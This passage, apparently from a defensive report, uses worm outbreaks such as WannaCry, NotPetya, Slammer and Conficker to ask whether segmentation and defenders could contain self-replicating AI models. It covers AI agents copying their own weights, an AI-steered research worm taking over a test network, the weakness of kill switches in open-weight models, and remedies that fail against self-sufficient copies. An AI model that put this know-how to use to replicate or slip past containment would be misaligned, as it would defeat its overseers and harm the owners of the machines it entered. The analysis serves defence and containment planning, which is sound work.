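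The public record also leaves out many failures. The NRC published its notice on Davis-Besse seven months after the infection, and one of its engineers told CBS News that the agency had heard about the incident "through the grapevine". The Pentagon kept the details of agent.btz classified until 2010. Stuxnet spread for at least a year before anyone noticed it, and Symantec's count of 100,000 infected computers includes only those that could contact the worm's servers over the Internet. The count therefore omits infected computers behind working air gaps, which are the ones needed to tell how many air gaps Stuxnet crossed.

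## How far worms spread once inside an organisation

In 2017 two worms exploited the same flaw in Windows file sharing, about six weeks apart. WannaCry could enter only computers that lacked the patch. NotPetya also used stolen administrator logins, so it could enter patched computers too. Much of the public evidence about how worms behave inside an organisation's network comes from these two outbreaks. People have variously blamed the damage on missing patches, flat (unsegmented) networks, and shared credentials, meaning login details that work on many machines. Each problem needs a different fix, and segmentation directly fixes only flat networks.

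### WannaCry in the English health service

WannaCry locked the computers it infected and demanded a ransom. On Friday 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office audits British government spending. Its *Investigation* (2017) examined the attack's effect on the National Health Service (NHS) in England, where 236 local organisations called trusts run the hospitals and other major services.

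The worm infected 34 trusts, locking staff out of their devices, and 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption but no infection. NHS England estimated that about 19,500 appointments were lost, and five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

The 46 uninfected trusts had much the same experience as the sites that disconnected in 1988. Some shut down email and other systems as a precaution because no central advice had reached them in time. Some cut their connection to N3, the broadband network that linked all NHS sites. Others lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. Staff went back to pen and paper, and trusts that turned off their email could not receive instructions from the national bodies.

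Every infected organisation had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Microsoft had released a patch in March, and NHS Digital, which managed the national computer systems, had told trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install it. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which the patch covered. About 5 per cent of NHS machines still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching. Some of these were scanners that only the supplier could update. The National Audit Office notes that trusts could have protected them by isolating them from the rest of the network, although staff might then have had to move results by hand.

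The investigation also found that managing Internet-facing firewalls would have protected organisations from infection, whether or not they had patched. This is plausible, since the worm travelled as file-sharing traffic, which a hospital has little reason to accept from the Internet. But nobody tested it by comparing unpatched trusts with and without strict firewalls. The worm also spread through N3, so a trust that accepted file-sharing traffic from N3 could catch it from another trust even if its own Internet firewall was strict. Each trust was in effect a segment of a national network, and its safety depended partly on how well the others secured their own connections.

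The firewall finding is about how the worm got in. The investigation has much less information on how far it spread inside each trust, because its main figures count organisations, not computers, but two details give some indication.

The first is size. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 employed more people than the median trust, and organisations with large Windows networks were among the worst affected. This fits with flat networks letting the worm spread, but a large organisation also has more places for a worm to enter. Some trusts said they had struggled to combine computer systems after mergers.

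WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 per cent of the NHS total. It infected about 14 per cent of trusts, so if the equipment was spread evenly, roughly 7 per cent of the devices in those trusts were infected. Separate networks may have protected some of the rest, but staff also unplugged an unknown number, and others may not have had the flaw WannaCry exploited.

Some trusts may also have escaped through lucky timing. Two NHS regions contained 29 of the infected trusts, and NHS England believes the worm reached those regions earlier in the day, before a researcher activated its kill switch that evening. The NHS figures therefore cover an outbreak that stopped after a few hours, so they probably understate how far WannaCry could have spread.

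### A new machine at TSMC

On 3 August 2018 a variant of WannaCry infected factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. TSMC (2018) explained that staff had made a mistake while installing software for a new production tool, and that the virus spread when they connected the tool to the company's network. Recovery took about three days. Liberty Times Net reported that the company put the cost at 2 per cent of its quarterly revenue, which is about $170 million.

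eTeknix's *TSMC Reports Full Recovery From Ransomware Attack* says that the worm spread to unpatched Windows 7 machines in several factories. If so, TSMC had left a flaw open for about 17 months after the patch came out and 15 months after WannaCry had made it famous.

An Internet-facing firewall, the remedy from the NHS investigation, would have been of little use here, just as it would have been against the contractors' laptops at Natanz. An internal boundary could have helped if, for example, TSMC had connected new tools only to a small test network until someone had checked them.

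TSMC also stated that "the degree of infection varied by fab" (chip factory), but did not say why. Segmentation could explain the difference, but so could some factories having patched more of their machines or staff there having pulled out the cables sooner.

### NotPetya and an administrator's login

NotPetya entered companies through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. About 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses used the program to pay their taxes, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). The attackers broke into the company that made M.E.Doc and altered its updates, which customers' computers then installed as usual. Firewalls let the update through because it came from a trusted supplier, so customers who followed the standard security advice to install updates promptly installed the worm as well.

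Inside a network, NotPetya could spread to unpatched machines by exploiting the flaw that WannaCry used. It could also collect the login details of people who had recently used an infected computer and use them to log in to other machines. This worked even on fully patched machines, because the worm needed only a login that they accepted.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) uses public sources to reconstruct the attack on Maersk, the Danish company that carries about a fifth of the world's trade. According to the report, a server in Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded the altered update on 22 June 2017, and an administrator logged on to that server on 26 June. The attackers triggered the worm the next day, and it spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes.

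Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* reports the account that Adam Banks, who was Maersk's chief technology and information officer, gave two years later. The visitor was a domain administrator, someone who controlled the system that manages logins for the whole company. He had logged on to make an inventory of the server before Maersk moved it to the cloud. His were the first credentials the worm stole, and Banks said they gave it "the keys to the kingdom". It infected 55,000 personal computers and 7,000 servers before it "basically ran out of things to infect".

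Accounts differ on how well Maersk had patched its machines. Banks said that the company had patched appropriately against the flaw. Maersk told investors in its *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017) that patches "were not an effective protection in this case". But according to Steinberg and colleagues, some servers ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported, and the company's technology executives had complained about its patching. These accounts could all be true, because Maersk had tens of thousands of computers. Once the worm had a domain administrator's login, a few hundred more or fewer unpatched machines would hardly have changed the result.

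### The rebuild and the copy in Ghana

Maersk lost about 49,000 laptops and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers, according to Banks. (He also said the worm infected 7,000 servers, more than the 6,200 total, so the numbers are approximate.) Cranes and gates stopped working properly at 17 of the company's 76 port terminals. For several days employees took bookings through WhatsApp and personal email accounts.

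In BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory*, the chair says staff reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. Idaho National Laboratory says all global applications were back after 13 days and full restoration took several weeks, while Steinberg and colleagues say nearly two months.

Maersk's recovery depended on a machine that had been offline by accident. The company had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that record who may log in to what. They copied their data to one another, so if one failed, the others could restore it. This did not protect against losing all of them at once, and the worm wiped every controller it could reach. Without that data, Maersk had no easy way to bring its other systems back.

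After calling hundreds of local staff, the recovery team found one intact controller in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office before the worm arrived. The office's connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain.

This version is based mainly on an article by Andy Greenberg in *Wired*, and BTW Media cautions that it is not a forensic finding. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that Andy Powell, Maersk's head of security, said the surviving copy was in Lagos. The handover in Nigeria may explain the confusion. In both versions, the copy survived because of a power cut, and no firewall at Maersk had protected its domain controllers.

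Maersk's staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network, and the worm had finished spreading long before then. An AI model that had to copy its own weights would have been slower. If each copy made another every 30 to 60 minutes, as Palisade's agents did, there would be between 4 and 16 copies after two hours.

### The parts that escaped

Several organisations lost one part to NotPetya and kept another. These are the closest thing to evidence that internal boundaries limited the spread.

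Maersk, one of them, told investors that the worm affected only its container businesses (the shipping line, the port terminals and a logistics company) and that the other six of its nine businesses operated normally. This is hard to reconcile with the case study's suggestion that all of Maersk's machines were on a single network. However, Idaho National Laboratory says that the worm also affected tugboat and oil tanker operations, which belonged to two of those six businesses. In a call with investors, Maersk described the effect on its energy businesses as "very limited", which implies that there was some.

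A clearer case is the delivery company FedEx, which had bought a European competitor, TNT Express, in May 2016. TNT used the Ukrainian software, and NotPetya disrupted its operations worldwide. FedEx (2017) said that the systems of all its other companies were unaffected. CEP-Research's *TNT cyberattack reduces FedEx Express Q1 earnings by $300 million* (2017) quotes FedEx's chief information officer, Rob Carter, as saying that the attack had been "completely contained to TNT".

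The most likely explanation is that FedEx had not finished joining the two networks. When the worm struck, 13 months after the purchase, FedEx was still replacing TNT's old systems with its own. If this explanation is right, the unfinished merger worked as segmentation. TNT's own network seems to have been less segmented, since Carter listed better segmentation among the improvements that followed the attack.

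NotPetya infected 10,000 machines at the drug company Merck within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes, and over 40,000 in total. These figures come from a New Jersey court's opinion in a dispute between Merck and its insurers, as reported in PropertyCasualty360's *Merck Cyberattack Damages Don't Fall Within Policy Exclusion for Hostile/Warlike Action* (2023).

If the outbreak started from one machine, the number of infected machines doubled about every seven seconds for the first minute and a half. The next doubling took three and a half minutes, 30 times as long. Something had slowed the worm without stopping it. Boundaries between parts of the network could have slowed it, but so could an overloaded network or a shortage of machines that accepted its stolen logins.

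None of this measures how much segmentation limits a worm's spread. The statements about Maersk and FedEx come from the companies themselves, which had reason to reassure investors. Neither company said what connections existed between its infected and uninfected parts, or whether the stolen logins would have worked in both. A business with a separate network usually has separate administrators too, so either the separate network or the separate administrators could have protected the uninfected parts.

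A related worm, Bad Rabbit, later infected a Maersk employee's computer in Russia but spread to no other device in the company. Maersk had a new system that automatically disconnects suspicious machines, and Banks credited it with containing the worm. But Maersk had also been restricting administrators' privileges, so this case does not isolate one cause either.

### What segmentation would have changed

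Accounts of the Maersk case differ on how much segmentation would have helped. Steinberg and colleagues conclude that it would have significantly contained the damage, while a Maersk insider quoted by Sekurak, a Polish security site, says only that it "would help to slow the spread". Steinberg and colleagues also report that Maersk's technology staff had planned and budgeted for a redesign of the network's security, but that the company never carried it out because it did not count towards the executives' bonuses.

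Banks, who was responsible for Maersk's network, emphasises credentials. At a previous employer in the payments industry, staff had no permanent administrator rights and applied for temporary ones when a job required them. He guessed that with the same system at Maersk, the worm would have hit 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000.

The rough formula *R* = *n* × *v* helps to separate these views, because segmentation lowers *n*, the number of reachable machines, while patches and credentials both affect *v*, the share that the worm can enter. Let *p* be the share that lack the patch and *c* the share that accept a login the worm has stolen. A machine is safe only if it has the patch and also rejects the login, so

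*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

if the two are independent. The last column of the table shows how many machines each copy can reach before the reproduction number rises above 1.

| Machines without the patch | Machines that accept the stolen login | Machines the worm can enter | Reachable machines at which *R* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 2 |
| 1% | 0% | 1% | 100 |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 1.05 |
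| 1% | 90% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 34 |

Patching helps greatly in the first two rows, which resemble WannaCry, because it raises the limit from 2 reachable machines to 100. The same patching achieves almost nothing in the next two rows, which resemble NotPetya at Maersk. Segmentation cannot bring the reproduction number below 1 there either, because no useful network restricts each machine to a single neighbour. Segmentation can only save the segments that the worm cannot reach at all.

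In the last row, the company has patched its machines and limited where each login works, so the worm dies out if each copy can reach fewer than 34 machines. That is achievable, since the average machine at Basta and colleagues' university could reach about 13 after microsegmentation. Segmentation is most effective against a worm that already has trouble infecting machines.

Segmentation can also protect unpatched machines, as it could have protected the NHS's old scanners, and a stolen password is useless against a machine the thief cannot contact. Security Boulevard's *Lessons from nPetya one year later* (2018) suggests using firewalls to separate programs that update themselves from the core network. Maersk's tax software needed to contact its supplier, the tax authorities and a few accountants, but had no obvious need to contact crane systems on other continents.

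Shared credentials turn narrow permitted paths into wide ones. In the example firm, the office is allowed to exchange files with one server. A worm that can exploit only one flaw stays in the office if the firm has patched its servers. But the worm might steal the login of an administrator who manages every machine. If the firewall lets through logins as well as files, the worm can then reach the workshop without breaking any firewall rule. It logs in to the file server, logs in from there to the update server in the same segment, and infects the workshop through the update server's permitted path.

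Domain controllers make this worse because ordinary computers have to contact them to check logins, and a hub like that can defeat an otherwise well-segmented network. To keep a stolen login from crossing the network through a domain controller, the firm would need to restrict which machines can open an administrator's connection and use different administrator accounts for each segment. Neither measure is much use without the other, though security staff would probably call the first segmentation and the second access control.

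This matters for AI agents because companies give them accounts to work with. The insider whom Sekurak quotes recalls that Maersk often gave local administrator rights to service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, "to make things work", and that several applications would share one account. NotPetya had to steal its logins, but an AI agent set up the same way would already have a login with those rights. If it tried to copy itself into another segment, a firewall would have little to distinguish the attempt from routine administration.

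## Can defenders stop a spreading worm and remove it afterwards?

Maersk's staff needed about two hours to disconnect their network, and NotPetya had needed seven minutes to spread through it. If an outbreak doubles every *D* minutes and defenders take *T* minutes to respond, one copy becomes

2^(*T*/*D*)

copies in the meantime, as long as there are enough machines left to infect. With ten doublings before the response there are 1,024 copies, and with five there are 32, so halving the response time cuts the outbreak by much more than half. The speed of a worm and the speed of its defenders only mean something in relation to each other.

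### Slammer's ten minutes

Slammer, the worm that got into the Davis-Besse plant, began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) tracked it using networks that log unexpected traffic. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second). Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines on the Internet, at least 75,000. Code Red, which infected about 359,000 machines in July 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes.

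Both worms picked Internet addresses at random and tried to infect whatever was there. Code Red had to wait for each address to reply before it could go on. Slammer fitted into a single packet and needed no reply, so only the speed of the victim's connection held it back, and the average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a simulation study from the same year, give a formula for the rate at which each copy of such a worm finds new victims:

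β = *r* × *N* / 2³²

Here *r* is the number of addresses a copy tries per second, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses. For Slammer, β is 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion, or about 0.07, so each copy infects one new machine about every 14 seconds. The doubling time is 0.69/β, or about ten seconds. That is close to the measured figure, and the small gap would be expected if more than 75,000 machines were vulnerable, as the researchers suspected.

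Network operators reacted quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the type of traffic that Slammer used. This disrupted little, because few people needed that traffic for anything important. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), the journal version of the study, points out that if the worm had travelled as web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm did. The filters relieved congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, since almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. If the worm had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, defenders would probably have needed hours or days to work out what had happened, and might never have identified many of the victims.

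### How fast and how widely filters would have to act

*Internet Quarantine*, published soon after Slammer but using Code Red as its model, simulates outbreaks to find what a worm containment system would have to achieve, whatever technology it used. The simulations include 360,000 vulnerable machines, and each infected machine tries ten random addresses a second. Because a worm that happens to find victims early can spread much faster than average, the paper runs each case at least 100 times and reports the infection level that 95 per cent of outbreaks stayed under. A defence succeeds if it keeps infections to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines for 24 hours, which the paper estimates is about the shortest time in which specialists could produce and distribute a cure.

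The simulations compared two kinds of filter. A blacklist blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, so defenders must detect each new victim separately. A content filter blocks traffic that contains a known piece of the worm, so one sample is enough to stop every copy. In the first round of simulations, every machine on the Internet received the warning and applied the filter at once.

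Even then, defenders had to blacklist each infected machine within 20 minutes. At ten attempts a second, a copy takes about 20 minutes to find one victim, so a machine blocked sooner infects fewer than one other on average. This is the epidemic threshold again, with a reproduction number of β times the reaction time. Defenders could take two hours to deploy a content filter, because it stopped the whole outbreak once it took effect.

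Faster worms left much less time to react. To hold infections to 10 per cent when a worm made 100 attempts a second, the blacklist had to react within three minutes and the content filter within 18. At 1,000 attempts a second, the content filter had two minutes. Slammer made more than 1,000 attempts a second but had fewer machines to find, and by the formula it was equivalent to a worm making about 830 attempts a second in the simulated population. To hold Slammer to 10 per cent, a perfect worldwide filter would have had to start working within a little over two minutes of the first infection, but the real filters took most of an hour.

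In the second round of simulations, Moore and colleagues no longer assumed that everyone takes part. They built a map of the Internet from routing records of the day Code Red struck, placed 338,652 of its victims on it, and gave defenders a content filter with the two-hour reaction time that had worked before. When the customers of 75 per cent of networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. When the 40 best-connected Internet carriers filtered all traffic passing through them, it reached less than 5 per cent. Filtering by large carriers is more effective because they also handle traffic between other people's networks, whereas a customer's filter protects only that customer. The ten largest carriers alone could intercept almost 90 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines.

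In a simulation of a worm making 100 attempts a second, even filters at the 100 largest carriers could not hold infections below 18 per cent, however quickly they reacted. Those carriers covered about 99 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines, but a fast worm could spread through the rest. This supports the sceptics of boundaries, although the simulation assumed that nobody cleaned up infected machines, which gave every copy a full day to find the open paths.

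These results are hard to apply to AI. Content filtering relies on every copy of the worm looking the same, and Moore and colleagues note that if each copy looked different, a content filter would do no better than a blacklist. An AI-steered worm that works out a new attack for each target comes close to that case. Carriers can also read much less of the traffic than they could in 2003, because most of it is now encrypted. A model's weights are a better target for a content filter than its attacks, provided the weights cross the boundary unencrypted.

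### The doubling times compared

The AI prototypes have been far slower than Slammer. The Toronto worm reached half of the 33 machines in its test network in about five days. Going from one machine to 16 or 17 takes four doublings, so the average doubling time was about 30 hours. The early doublings were probably faster, because a worm slows down as it runs out of targets. If the outbreak followed the usual S-shaped curve, its doubling time was about 24 hours at the start.

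| Outbreak | Doubling time | Time for one copy to become about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya at Merck, first 90 seconds | About 7 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Slammer, first minute | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Palisade's agents, if every copy kept making more | 30 to 60 minutes | 5 to 10 hours |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 6 hours |
| Toronto worm | 24 to 30 hours | 10 to 12 days |

The last column assumes an unlimited supply of victims, which none of these outbreaks had. The Palisade row also overstates the agents' speed, because they did not have to search for targets. Even so, it puts them in the same range as Code Red, which spread too fast for the system administrators of 2001. The Toronto worm is much slower, which Guan and colleagues attribute to the hundreds of model queries it makes for each target.

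Whether a doubling time of 30 hours is slow enough depends on how soon anyone notices. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 median of ten days to detect an intrusion, which would allow eight doublings, or 256 copies. With a doubling time of 24 hours, it would allow 1,024. Half of all intrusions take longer than the median to find, and at the 30-hour rate each extra day multiplies the number of copies by about 1.7. Detection after five days would leave 16 copies, and detection after two weeks more than 2,000.

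Defenders may do better than that against this worm. The median comes from intruders who mostly tried to hide, whereas Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their prototype no means of concealment. It contacted other machines over unusual network ports, added its own login keys to each victim, and repeatedly used the same stolen logins. Any of these could alert a monitoring system, and a defender who had recognised the pattern could search for it on every machine. But the researchers say the traces result from how they built the prototype, and warn that an attacker could use the same abilities to avoid detection.

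If defenders have to find each infected machine separately, as with a blacklist, the worm's doubling time determines how fast they must react. When a worm doubles every 30 hours, each copy infects a new machine about every 43 hours. Defenders who find and isolate each infected machine within that time keep the reproduction number below 1. For Slammer, the limit is 12 seconds. An organisation with staff on duty every day could plausibly meet a 43-hour limit, but if the model became ten times faster, the limit would fall to about four hours, which is less than one night.

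Patching is unlikely to be fast enough to stop a worm. Moore and colleagues report that it took 16 days for most of Code Red's victims to repair the flaw, and thousands still had not done so after six weeks. The Toronto prototype could exploit newly published flaws within hours.

### Conficker's entry into protected networks

A fast response can stop an outbreak, but someone still has to clean the machines already infected. The best evidence on how well cleanup works comes from Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers.

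Microsoft had released a patch four weeks earlier, outside its normal monthly schedule, because it expected someone to write a worm. According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, one security company estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. The first version of Conficker could enter an unpatched machine directly over the network if no firewall blocked it. It also concentrated on computers on the same internal network, so it spread quickly through companies that were slow to patch.

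A second version, released at the end of December, could also guess weak passwords on shared folders and copy itself onto USB sticks. The sticks carried it to computers it could not otherwise have reached, including some inside the US government. They also reinfected computers that had been cleaned, because people saved their files to a stick before the cleaning and plugged it back in afterwards. The worm now combined methods of entry that Slammer, agent.btz and the Morris worm had used separately, and patching blocked only one of them.

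Unlike Slammer, Conficker used little of a computer's power or bandwidth. It turned off security software and waited for instructions, and nobody knew what its author wanted it for.

### Blocking 50,000 names a day

Each infected machine calculated a list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could calculate the same list in advance, register one of the names and put new instructions there. To prevent this, defenders had to block all 250. The worm also checked a cryptographic signature on everything it received, so defenders could not use the names to send it their own instructions.

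Researchers soon worked out how to predict the lists. At first one small firm, Support Intelligence, registered the names at its own expense and pointed them at researchers' servers, which recorded the address of every infected machine that contacted them. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how this grew into an international effort. Piscitello worked for ICANN, which coordinates the Internet's domain names. In early February 2009, ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and the companies that run .com and similar endings met in Atlanta and agreed to block the names at the source. The alliance became known as the Conficker Working Group, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of the worm's author.

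The worm's author responded within weeks with a third version, discovered in late February. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across about 110 endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to win the cooperation of more than 100 national registries. Some refused to block anything without a court order, even though the list changed every day. Piscitello concludes that blocking names does not scale, because the worm's author can lengthen the list with almost no effort, while defenders must do more work for each added name.

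The longer list also had a drawback for the worm's author. Each infected machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 domain names, so if the defenders missed one, only about 1 per cent of the machines would contact it that day. With the earlier versions, which tried every name on the list, all the machines that were online would have contacted it. But machines infected with the third version could also find one another and pass on updates directly, which no registry could block.

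The group slipped up twice in March, and the worm's author moved nearly a million machines to the third version. In April, many of those machines installed a program that displayed false virus warnings and sold a useless fix for $50 to $100. Close to a million people bought it. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people connected with the fraud.

Almost everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the Conficker Working Group had achieved its main aim, which was to keep the worm's author from controlling the millions of machines infected with the first two versions. It is hard to know how much credit the working group deserves. The author never seems to have tried very hard to use the network for anything worse than distributing a fake antivirus program, and some interviewees wondered whether publicity had been the main deterrent.

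### A million machines six years later

Blocking the names cut the infected machines off from the worm's author, but the machines kept infecting others because the worm needed no instructions to spread. In most countries the number of infected machines continued to rise until about the end of 2010, almost two years after the blocking began.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the researchers' server logs to follow the decline in 62 countries up to September 2014. Many Internet providers change their customers' addresses, typically every day in Germany, so one infected computer can look like several. The study therefore compared the number of different addresses seen per hour instead of per week.

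Nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker after six years. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37 per cent a year. At that rate, it halves in about 18 months and falls by 99 per cent in about ten years. The annual decline ranged from 23 per cent in the slowest countries to more than 50 per cent in the fastest. Cleanup seemed even slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP, one of the systems Conficker could infect, so much of the decline may have come from people buying new computers.

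Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help Internet providers warn infected customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up Conficker faster than others. Staff at the German centre told the researchers that much of the country's work on Conficker had come before the centre opened. With so few countries running centres, the comparison could also have missed a modest effect, but it should have shown a large one.

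The researchers suggest that some providers ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. They consider this a mistake because a machine that still has Conficker is probably open to other attacks. In late 2014, about 15 per cent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous program, also appeared in the Conficker logs. When the researchers compared the lists day by day to reduce the distortion from changing addresses, the share fell to 6 per cent, which is still far more than chance would produce.

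The record may understate how well companies can remove a worm, because most of the remaining infections were on ordinary customers' Internet connections. A firm with its own technical staff can find its infected machines and is responsible for cleaning them. Maersk rebuilt 45,000 computers in ten days because it could not operate without them. Conficker's victims could keep using their infected computers, and many probably never knew about the infection.

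Zhou and Freeman expect AI models to spread on small household devices. Owners have even less reason to check these than Windows computers, and few of the devices have antivirus software. Conficker persisted for years after its author abandoned it, so replicators on household devices probably could too.

### WannaCry's kill switch

WannaCry, which struck the NHS in 2017, was much easier to stop because each new copy first tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody had registered, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the name on the first day of the outbreak and registered it for about ten dollars, intending only to track the infections. From then on, any copy that could reach the domain shut down before locking files or spreading.

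Blocking the domains that Conficker contacted took away its author's control, but the worm kept spreading. The blocking also took daily work by organisations around the world. WannaCry, by contrast, stopped spreading when it got a response from a particular domain. Registering that domain, which one person could do in an afternoon, ended most of the outbreak but did not help the computers that were already locked.

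The switch also failed on machines that could not reach the Internet directly, because the worm got no answer and kept spreading. Firewalls that blocked the domain name therefore allowed the worm to spread behind them, so security agencies had to tell organisations to let the traffic through.

Defenders cannot count on finding a kill switch like WannaCry's in another worm. WannaCry's author included it for reasons nobody has established, and anyone who modified the worm could remove it. An AI developer could try to build a similar switch into a model, but it would be a weak safeguard in an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can alter both the weights and the software around them.

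### Shutting down the Internet

If an AI system had copied itself around the world and threatened large numbers of people, governments might consider much more destructive measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assesses three such measures for the research organisation RAND. He chose options that could work worldwide and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. He therefore leaves out segmentation and cutting the power to particular data centres, though he considers both likely to be critical parts of any overall strategy.

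The first option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, where they produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Each pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Even then the effect is uncertain, because a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be among the best-protected buildings. The pulse would probably do more damage to the power grid, which people also depend on, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

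The second option, shutting down the Internet, comes closest to what defenders have done against worms. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

| Method | What the United States would have to control | Why an AI system might survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the routes that tell networks where to send traffic | Nearly all of the largest carriers, many of them foreign | It might set up other routes through smaller networks |
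| Turning off the servers at the top of the domain name system | 12 operators, nine of them American | It could use numerical addresses, and stored copies of the records would keep working for about a day |
| Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 cables, some of them still planned | Private links and satellites would remain |

Disabling the 10 or 20 largest Internet exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But Vermeer finds "few, if any, true centralized points of failure" through which anyone could turn off the whole network. A shutdown would also only contain the AI system. Defenders would still have to remove every copy without the Internet to coordinate the work. Sites that disconnected during the 1988 worm outbreak faced this problem on a small scale.

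The third option is to release other software against the AI system. One type, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the AI system needs. Another would find and delete copies of the AI system. This second type might have an advantage because it could run on whole data centres, while the AI system would have only stolen machines. But it would have to be independent enough to win and still remain under human control, and Vermeer doubts that both are possible. He considers this approach more promising than the others, though highly speculative.

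Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that the priority should be to prevent one. These conclusions follow from his scenario, in which the AI system can survive without people to maintain its machines and may be cleverer than its opponents. They apply much less well to something like the Toronto worm, which spreads slowly and relies on ordinary security weaknesses. He also doesn't consider having a few dozen large carriers filter out harmful traffic, the measure that did best in *Internet Quarantine*. If the carriers could recognise that traffic, filtering would be far less destructive than a shutdown.

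Someone would first have to decide to take any of these measures. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants playing senior US officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to work out who or what was responsible. The number of infected machines can keep doubling while officials investigate.

### Remedies that need a central point

The most successful measures against Conficker and WannaCry worked because every copy of each worm checked the same place, Conficker for orders and WannaCry for a signal to stop. Instruction-only agents have a similar weakness because they all depend on companies that host models. A self-sufficient copy, which runs its own weights on the machine it occupies and takes orders from nobody, does not have this weakness.

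| Remedy | What it relies on | Use against a self-sufficient copy |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking domain names, as with Conficker | Copies that look up names to get orders | None |
| Kill switch, as with WannaCry | A check that the author built in | None, unless the developer built one in and nobody has removed it |
| Cutting off access to a hosted model | A company that runs the model | None |
| Filtering by large carriers | Traffic that the carriers can recognise | Can slow further spread; does not remove copies |
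| Isolating a segment | Control of the paths into and out of it | Stops spread across the boundary; copies inside keep running |
| Finding and cleaning each machine | An owner who knows about the infection and acts | Works, one machine at a time |

The Toronto worm falls in between, since most of its copies depend on the few infected hosts that have suitable processors. Defenders may not be able to rely on that dependence for long. Conficker's author added direct links between machines in the third version, soon after defenders began to exploit the worm's central point.

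The remedies that still work against a self-sufficient copy depend on the network or on the owners of the machines. Judging by Conficker, owners can take years to act, but a large model is much easier to notice than Conficker was. It occupies most of the memory of expensive processors that somebody bought or rented for another purpose, and that person is likely to notice when their work slows down or stops. A model small enough to run unnoticed on a television box would not give the box's owner that warning.

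## Does an attacker that can reason cross boundaries more easily?

Slammer had one way into a machine, and the Morris worm had a handful. When a boundary blocked every route a worm had, the worm could not look for another, but a human intruder or an AI agent can. Several experiments in 2026 tested how well AI agents break into networks, and some also tested whether the agents could then copy themselves.

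In the formula *R* = *n* × *v*, the ability to reason should raise *v*, the share of reachable machines that an attacker can enter, because an agent can use whatever weakness a machine has. It might also raise *n*, if the agent finds a chain of permitted paths that a simpler program would never follow. Reasoning does not open a route that a sound firewall blocks. The experiments provide good evidence on *v* but little on *n*, because most had no barriers between machines.

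### The Toronto worm on a flat network

Guan and colleagues ran the Toronto worm 15 times in a simulated company network, for seven days each time. The flat network had 33 virtual machines, a mix of servers, workstations and small connected devices. None of them ran antivirus software, a firewall or intrusion detection software, and the researchers had planted at least one weakness in each. The worm started on a machine inside the network, so it never had to get past an outer boundary. It had no advance information about the other machines. It could also use graphics processors outside the network, which stood in for machines infected earlier in the outbreak.

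On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took over 23.1 of the 33 machines and started working copies on 20.4. The paper reports the takeovers as "73.8% of the network", but that percentage is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses found. The share of all 33 machines taken over was 70 per cent. The paper's replication figure, 61.8 per cent, is also a share of all 33.

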